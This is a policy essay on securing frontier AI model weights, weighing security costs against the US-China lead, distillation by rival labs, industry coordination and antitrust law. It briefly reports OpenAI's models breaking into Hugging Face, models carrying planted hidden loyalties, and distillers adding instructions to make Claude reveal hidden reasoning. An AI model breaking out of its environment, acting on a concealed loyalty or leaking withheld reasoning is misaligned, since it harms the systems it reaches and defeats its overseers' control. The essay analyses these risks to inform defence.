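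Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the implied pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have caused a scandal, but there will probably be much less of one if Anthropic publishes a report acknowledging high risk and goes ahead anyway. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic meant what it said, and might have helped to solve the collective action problem. They fear that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if collective action is the obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

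Still, their overall view became more positive as they studied the change. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, along with the new risk reports and published goals, to a promise it wouldn't keep.

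This seems right about honesty, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic promised enough. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that Anthropic could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its published safety goals. A promise to spend a fixed share of its budget on reaching SL4 wouldn't depend on competitors, and would be much stronger evidence that the company wants the joint outcome it recommends.

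### When "only if others do" is an excuse

The companies' argument is strongest for measures that slow research a lot. If SL5 sets a lab back by months each year, a lab that adopts it alone may soon have nothing at the frontier to protect. The argument is much weaker for preparation that costs money but barely slows research, because a lab can do that whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier so that less responsible developers aren't the ones leading. But stealing its best model would give one of those developers months of progress. A company with this strategy therefore has a stronger reason than most to pay for security, even if nobody else does.

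Events in 2026 suggest that labs can act alone when they want to. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers in the spring without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI went further in the summer, after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, stronger isolation of research systems, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI says meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

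OpenAI did not make any of this conditional on Google or Anthropic doing the same. This is limited evidence against the claim that competition makes costly security impossible. The delays lasted weeks, while SL4 or SL5 could slow a lab for years. The measures were also mainly meant to stop OpenAI's own models from getting out, although isolated networks make theft harder too. And OpenAI was responding to a public failure for which it was widely blamed. A lab faces no such pressure when a foreign intelligence service has quietly copied its weights.

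Timing is also a problem for all the conditional promises. Anthropic's commitments about highly capable models apply once such a model exists or is close, and Google's recommendation of SL4 applies once a model can automate research. If Gekker and colleagues are right that SL4 takes two to three years, a lab that waits until then to see what its competitors do will be years late, even if every competitor is willing. It would be more useful for each lab to promise to start building towards SL4 now, and to make only the later and more disruptive steps depend on what the others do.

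## Does tighter security help or hurt a country competing with its rivals?

A government wants one of its labs to be ahead of foreign rivals, and doesn't much mind which. In practice the argument is about the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese labs some months behind. Tighter security could protect that lead, or it could erode it by slowing American labs down.

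### The case on each side

The American plan is to innovate faster than China and keep the best chips away from it. If Chinese spies can steal the results, China also gets much of the benefit. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) warns that China could use espionage or sabotage to reach the most advanced AI first and gain military and economic superiority.

A protected lead also gives a country time to be careful. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. A theft would therefore leave the leader less time to make AI safer.

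Opponents of strict security also base their case on the short US lead. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). Sacks was talking about speed in general, but the point applies to security because strict measures are certain to slow a lab down, even if the theft they guard against might never happen. Rivals can also catch up in ways that a secure enclave for model weights would not block. And once AI does much of AI research, a lab that loses a month may also lose the improvements it would have built on that month's work.

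### A break-even calculation

If a country has a nine-month lead and its labs adopt security controls that slow their research by 10%, after two years they will be 2.4 months behind where they would have been. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the controls break even if they cut the chance of theft by about 27 percentage points (2.4 divided by 9). Cutting it from 40% to 10% would be worthwhile, but cutting it from 20% to 2% wouldn't.

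Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Its comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 found a gap of six to seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights), and says that tighter rules on renting chips and on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

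Some measures make the lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, 2026). But a percentage on a test doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese models are, and the difference has grown since. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese one 47, though the index had also changed its method. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found open models four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with unpublished questions.

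Most of these estimates also leave out models that labs haven't released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for them, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Spies can steal a model before its release, so an estimate of what theft could erase should include these models. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the US has a public lead of seven months and that theft could erase a lead of nine months.

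The table gives the cut in the chance of a lead-ending theft, in percentage points, that would justify a slowdown lasting two years.

| Lead | 5% slowdown (1.2 months) | 10% slowdown (2.4 months) | 20% slowdown (4.8 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 | 60 | Cannot break even |
| 7 months | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| 9 months | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| 14 months | 9 | 17 | 34 |

A shorter lead makes security harder to justify, because there is less to protect and the same slowdown uses up a larger share of it. In the earlier example, strict controls slow a lab by three and a half months a year, so two years of them would use up a seven-month lead.

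Nobody knows the real chance of a theft, but a lot depends on how many labs act. In the earlier example of five labs, securing all of them cut the risk by 57 points, comfortably enough to justify a 10% slowdown with a seven-month lead, while securing one cut it by only 7. (A single lab's slowdown might not cost the country much either, if another American lab is close behind and keeps going at full speed.)

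### What a theft would really take away

The calculation is often too pessimistic in assuming that a theft ends the lead, because the thief still needs computing power to run the stolen model. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top US labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. With a sixteenth of the computing power, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the same model. That would be plenty for a team of hackers, but it would be a serious handicap in a race to automate research.

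A stolen model also loses value as newer ones are released. According to one tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median time between a leading lab's frontier releases was 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. At that pace, the lab would release about four newer models in seven months, and by then the thief might have matched the stolen model without stealing it. If a theft erases only half of a seven-month lead, security that slows the lab by 10% has to cut the risk of theft by 69 percentage points to break even, instead of 34.

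That correction doesn't apply to an intelligence service that stays inside the network, because it can take the next model too. It also matters much less once a stolen model can do AI research, because the thief could use it to build a successor.

The calculation also assumes that China keeps advancing at full speed while the US slows down. ChinaTalk doubts this because Chinese labs depend partly on American progress. They copy American labs' outputs, adopt proven techniques, and buy training data and practice environments cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. If half of the slowdown carried over, a 10% American slowdown would shorten the US lead by only 1.2 months, and the break-even point would fall to 17 points.

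ChinaTalk's argument was about deliberate limits on AI development, but it also applies to security. The argument depends on Chinese labs having few ideas of their own, but they have made real advances in efficiency.

With a seven-month lead, security that slows research by 10% would have to cut the risk of theft by somewhere between about 17 and 69 percentage points to be worthwhile. That range is too wide to settle whether SL5 is worth it today, but less disruptive measures are easier to judge. Controls that slow research by 1% delay it by a quarter of a month over two years, so they need to cut the risk by only about 3 points, or 7 if a theft would erase half the lead. The leading labs are still so exposed to foreign intelligence services that almost any competent measure of this kind should meet that threshold. Measures that slow research by 20% are very hard to justify on these grounds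 until a stolen model could do much of AI research.

These break-even points are based only on months gained or lost in the race. A theft can also harm people who have no part in the race, so the true break-even points are lower.

### Copying without breaking in

A rival can also copy much of what a model can do by asking it questions and training a weaker model on the answers, which is called distillation. Labs legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it becomes a security problem when a competitor does it secretly and on a large scale. SL5 would do little to stop this for any model that outsiders can use, because the competitor doesn't need access to the weights.

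American developers documented many distillation attacks in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and gave totals for several of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

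| Lab | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but switched to an older model because Fable's defences were too strong.

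These counts come from Anthropic, which is making the accusation. China's commerce ministry called US officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation baseless in fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026). But the US government reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's. A White House memorandum of 23 April, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), described deliberate campaigns run mainly from China. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

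Washington had few legal tools to act on the accusations. In June, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) noted that export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation. The labs did more to stop it. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and restricted access to Claude's reasoning, and said in October that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (The Straits Times). OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

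Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways round the new safeguards. Even if a model's reasoning is hidden, customers who use it to write software have to see its code and actions, and a rival can train on those. Coding is the ability a rival would most want to copy if it hoped to automate AI research.

IFP estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead. The estimate rests partly on experiments by DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one in which a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. However, a small model with a strong teacher has far more to gain from distillation than a lab that is already close to the frontier.

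*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come afterwards from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which each lab has to do for itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a lot with some abilities and little with others, especially where a lab has already built its own training process.

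The estimate of six and a half months is therefore uncertain, and probably towards the high end for the strongest Chinese labs. Copying also has limits. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake it.

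Even if distillation gains rivals only three months, stopping it looks more worthwhile than SL5. Hindustan Times reports that the countermeasures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, which is a lot of money but wouldn't directly slow research. The two kinds of protection also support each other. If the US ended distillation and its lead grew from seven months to 13, a 10% slowdown would break even at 18 points instead of 34. A rival that can no longer copy Claude's answers also has more reason to steal its weights, which would let it generate as many answers as it liked, with the reasoning included.

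Anthropic claims that both closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It has a commercial interest in both policies, but tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also say distillation deserves particular attention, because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable.

Rivals also learn from published research, but this is less worrying. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that leading labs in both countries already understand most of the general science of AI progress, so publishing more of it would hardly change the balance. They make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. A country that tried to keep all its research secret would slow its own researchers to hide a lot that its rivals already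 know.

### Would vetting drive away foreign researchers?

American labs depend heavily on people born abroad. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the US in 2025. Some are surely US citizens by now, but many others would face difficult questions under strict vetting. If vetting caused one in ten of these researchers to leave, the US would lose about 3.6% of its top researchers. Those who went to China would take their knowledge with them, which an air gap can't prevent.

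So far, few Chinese-origin AI researchers seem inclined to leave the US. Of 100 who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and have far fewer chips to experiment with. These are strong reasons to stay, and vetting wouldn't remove them. However, most of these researchers never went through anything like the draft SL5 checks, so we can't infer from these figures how many would accept such checks. A researcher who refuses could also move to a less strict American lab, which would hurt the stricter lab but not the country's talent pool.

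How much vetting hurts a lab's competitiveness depends on how the lab does it. A ban on foreign citizens would be the worst approach, since it would exclude many loyal people and miss Americans who are security risks for other reasons, such as gambling debts. But a lab can't ignore nationality, because a foreign intelligence service can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control. The sensible compromise is graded checks, as in the draft SL5 standard, with systems designed so that most researchers never need the most thorough ones.

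### Could strong protection invite sabotage?

A different objection is that security could be too effective. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival lasting dominance, by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

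If that is right, SL5 takes away a rival's milder options. A government that can't steal a model or see how advanced it is may assume the worst, and one that can't quietly corrupt a training run may consider a missile strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still wanted weights kept away from terrorists and other rogue actors, but defences that stop a very capable criminal group also hinder a spy agency.

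Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr at RAND, have questioned whether such a stand-off would be stable. Unlike a nuclear launch, a training run that would produce a decisive advantage can't be recognised, so a state could strike too early or too late. Destroying a data centre would probably provoke retaliation, and it wouldn't destroy the methods or copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

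Weak security is also risky. It reassures only a rival that has broken in, and that rival can use what it stole to speed up its own project. If the leader suspects this, it has a reason to hurry. A government that worries about frightening its rivals can keep its models' weights secret while telling those rivals what the models can do and how it controls the models, perhaps as part of an agreement.

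The objection is also weak at today's security levels. Even if a lab reached SL4, a determined rival would still have a chance of seeing inside. The objection becomes serious only if one country is about to gain an overwhelming advantage behind defences that nobody can penetrate. That country would need diplomacy as well as strong security.

### Countries and companies without a secret to keep

Most countries have no lead to protect. If a national lab's best model is weaker than one that anyone can download, a foreign government gains little by stealing its weights, and strict secrecy would put the lab further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January, so a national lab has to be quite close to the frontier before its weights are worth stealing.

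Smaller countries should worry more about tampering. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the companies already running Chinese models on local servers to save money. A government that does the same keeps its data at home, but it can't easily tell whether someone has planted a hidden loyalty in the model. Checking for one costs much less than building an SL5 data centre and doesn't slow anyone's research. A small country that supplies chips or hosts American data centres is in a different position, because another country's lead depends partly on its security, and it may lose business if it is careless.

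Secrecy stops mattering for developers once they publish their weights. Most leading Chinese labs publish theirs, which some people in China see as a way to compete with richer rivals. ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translated Chinese blog post, notes that when Washington considered restricting open models after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, more than 270 technology companies and organisations signed a letter defending them. A closed Chinese model would probably not have attracted as much American support.

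Developers of open models still have things worth protecting, such as their training methods and unreleased models. Preventing tampering matters even more to them than to closed labs, because they cannot withdraw a corrupted model, as a closed lab could, once people have downloaded it to their own computers.

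## What can companies arrange among themselves?

Labs that would tighten security if their competitors did the same can coordinate without waiting for a government to require it. They can warn one another about attacks, agree on what each security level means, and make the same demands of their suppliers. Several groups already do some of this, but none requires companies to protect their model weights to a particular level.

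| Arrangement | What participants share | Who takes part | What binds them | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force (March 2025) | Expertise on what SL5 requires | People from labs, data centre operators, chip makers and government | Nothing | A draft standard; work on mock data centres |
| RAND's SL3 standard | A common meaning for SL3 | RAND | Nothing | A talk in July 2026 |
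| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Warnings about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | A sharing agreement from March 2025 | Private exchanges; published guidance |
| Nvidia's alliance (July 2026) | Open models, data and defensive tools | Nvidia and 36 other companies | Voluntary membership | An open-source project from Nvidia |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Regular meetings about safety standards | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | A public promise | A signed text |

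### Standards that nobody has to follow

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months. Its executive track looks for obstacles and steers the work. According to Thiergart and colleagues, its technical track has about 100 people, working in separate groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. Besides the draft standard, the Institute expects prototypes that work across a whole computing cluster, and proposals for joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

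The draft's acknowledgements list 19 people, including four from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This is decent evidence that people who know the labs' systems have commented on the draft, but it doesn't show that either lab has endorsed the standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people listed don't necessarily agree with everything in the draft. Even if a lab's security chief agreed with all of it, only the chief executive and the board could commit the company to spending billions of dollars on it. An order for chips that meet the standard's requirements would be much better evidence that a lab intends to use it.

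RAND seems to be working on a standard for SL3, which is less ambitious and may be useful sooner. NIST scheduled a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard" for the July workshop on data centre security. At present nobody can say exactly what "at or just below SL3" means. If RAND turns its list of SL3 measures into requirements that an inspector can check, two inspectors who visit the same lab should reach the same conclusion, and customers and insurers could write SL3 into contracts without arguing over the definition.

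The workshop also drew in a hyperscaler. Lowell Wofford of AWS gave a talk and helped to chair the session on computing infrastructure.

### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

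Sharing warnings about threats is probably the easiest kind of cooperation for rivals. A lab that catches a fake job applicant working for a foreign service can warn the others with almost no harm to its research. Without the warning, the same person may apply to another lab. Warnings also help against distillation, since an operator whose accounts Anthropic has banned may open new ones at OpenAI.

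But a lab can share only what it notices, and the most capable attackers are the hardest to notice. It may also hesitate to tell competitors about an embarrassing break-in. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell how often members pass on anything important. The agreement also sets no minimum level of security, so a careless lab can receive everyone else's warnings without improving its own defences.

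Other industries have permanent centres for this work, and American banks have had one since 1999. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre's stated purpose was to share AI-related threat information across critical infrastructure, so it would mainly help power companies, hospitals and other organisations that AI might endanger. A centre for protecting weights would need different members, including data centre operators and chip makers as well as labs. The six companies that signed the Forum's agreement include three hyperscalers, but not Nvidia or any company that only runs data centres.

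Nvidia started its own security alliance after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, Microsoft and SpaceX are among the members, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are absent. According to the headline, OpenAI wasn't invited, so its absence isn't evidence that it refused to join.

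The alliance has a different purpose from the SL5 Task Force. Nvidia wants defenders to have capable models that they can inspect, change and run on their own machines. Hugging Face had tried to use leading American models to analyse the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Open models could help a lab defend its network, but promoting them does little to keep weights secret. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since companies that run their own models need chips.

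### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the executives were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. They agreed to four layers of controls:

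1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers mentions protecting weights. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, which treats cybersecurity as a matter of the danger models pose to others. Companies promise, for example, that their models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". One could stretch this wording to cover tampering, because a model with a secret loyalty doesn't behave as its developer intended, but it's much harder to apply it to a spy who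 copies a model and leaves the original unchanged.

Amazon and Microsoft are two of the companies that host the most valuable weights. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were at the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord has no legal force. It also doesn't create a common auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies with very different controls could both pass their audits. Musk described the arrangement as "grading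 each other's homework" and thought this better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Under the published terms, however, each company works with an outside auditor, and rivals don't inspect one another.

Still, a serious promise about weights would also need outside audits and a responsible board committee. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could decide there to ask their auditors to check security against RAND's levels too, which would make the accord much more relevant to theft.

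### Coordinating through suppliers

Rival labs can get the same protections without agreeing with one another. If each lab separately writes the same public standard into its contracts, then hyperscalers, data centre operators and chip makers face one set of demands.

A lab's most valuable contract terms with a hyperscaler or data centre operator are those that apply before anything has gone wrong. The lab could insist on the right to inspect the site, a report within hours of any suspected break-in, and the right to remove its model without penalty if the site fails an inspection. It has to ask for these terms before it signs, because power is so scarce that it may have nowhere else to go afterwards. Scarcity also lets suppliers turn down demanding customers. However, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would lose money if the labs' models lost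 their value.

Chip features are harder to arrange because there may be no single customer willing to pay for one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tamper resistance would cost a chip maker $600 million to develop, and that five buyers would each pay $200 million extra for it. Three orders would cover the cost, but one would leave the chip maker $400 million short, so each buyer has a reason to wait for others to order first. The chip maker can solve this by offering to build the feature once three buyers have signed, with nobody owing anything until then. The buyers don't need to speak to one another, as long as they sign before the chip's design is fixed.

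A common standard would also make audits cheaper. A data centre that hosts three labs could satisfy all of them with one audit, where it might otherwise need three, each with its own checklist. The detailed findings would help an attacker, so the auditor should give most customers only the rating and share the list of weaknesses only with the few people who have to fix them.

Insurance has limited power to improve labs' security. In the earlier example, the $1 billion security upgrade would cut a fully insured lab's fair premium by $360 million, the same amount it would save the lab without insurance. The lab still wouldn't buy the upgrade, because the premium reflects harm to other people only if the law makes the lab pay for it. Insurance does give an outsider a financial reason to measure the lab's security honestly. But insurers would struggle to price a theft that may never be discovered,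 and many are reluctant to cover attacks by states. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

### What US law already protects

All this cooperation has to stay within competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. Courts usually apply this more lenient test to contracts between a lab and its suppliers, which is another advantage of working through suppliers.

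The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as set out in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help one another deal with cyber threats. An indicator might be the internet address an attack comes from. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing or sharing information about future competitive plans.

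This protection is in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between renewing it briefly and letting it lapse (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate's version wouldn't. The Republican senator Rand Paul won't support a long renewal without new limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

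On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first step towards a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that the parties were still negotiating, partly over the war with Iran. The legal basis for labs to warn one another therefore depends on a dispute unrelated to AI.

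A lapse wouldn't make the warnings illegal. In 2014, before the act existed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such a statement guides only the agencies' own actions. Courts may find it persuasive, but private parties can still sue. A cautious company lawyer might therefore tell the security team to share less until Congress acts.

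US antitrust law gives joint research partial protection. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* mentions the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the companies notify the government first, the act also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. Labs that wanted to develop a tamper-resistant server together could use these protections.

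| What labs might do together | Probable position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about an attack | Exempt while the 2015 act is in force; low risk without it |
| Develop secure hardware jointly | Rule of reason, with limited damages after notification |
| Write a security standard that each lab is free to adopt | Rule of reason; low risk if smaller companies can take part |
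| Refuse, as a group, to buy from suppliers that don't meet the standard | Risky, because it may count as a boycott |
| Agree that nobody will release a model before reaching SL4 | Very risky, because it limits output |

### The lawsuit over slowing down

The last row is no longer hypothetical. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a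 July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that four executives who praised an idea in public had made an agreement. They don't object to a company slowing itself down, so a lab that delays its own model to improve security should be safe from this argument. It is less clear whether the conditional commitments in the labs' policies are safe. A lab that publishes a promise to delay its models if its competitors do the same is acting alone, but a hostile lawyer could describe the promise as an invitation to collude.

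Amodei had foreseen the problem and used the essay to ask the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

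Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out smaller ones. The worry is reasonable for security too, because Google could easily afford $1 billion for SL4 and a start-up couldn't. A standard that applied only to the most capable models would reduce the problem. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.

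Antitrust experts mostly agree with the current and former officials. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, most members of an expert panel opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The sample is small, as the Chamber quotes only seven answers, without names.

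One panellist cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision which suggests that good motives may not be enough to justify an agreement between competitors. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the rule of reason doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs that jointly delayed their models would be making much the same argument.

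*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The US antitrust agencies have added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

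On security, Altman's view seems closer to the truth than Amodei's. Labs can already exchange warnings, write standards and accept inspections. They could reduce their legal risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a specific plan. A plan for a common SL3 standard and shared inspectors, with each lab free to decide when to release its models, would have a good chance of approval. Amodei's case for a waiver is stronger if high security slows labs so much that they need to accept the delay together.

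### The nuclear precedent

Even a legal arrangement may not change how companies behave. The most encouraging example of industry self-regulation is American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

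INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers from other power companies, who watch how people work and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives do, and none of them wants to have the worst plant. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO, and poor grades raise their premiums.

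The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO with its power to close a plant. That power proved important at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years without much success. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the following year.

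Nuclear safety did improve. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. INPO can't take all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

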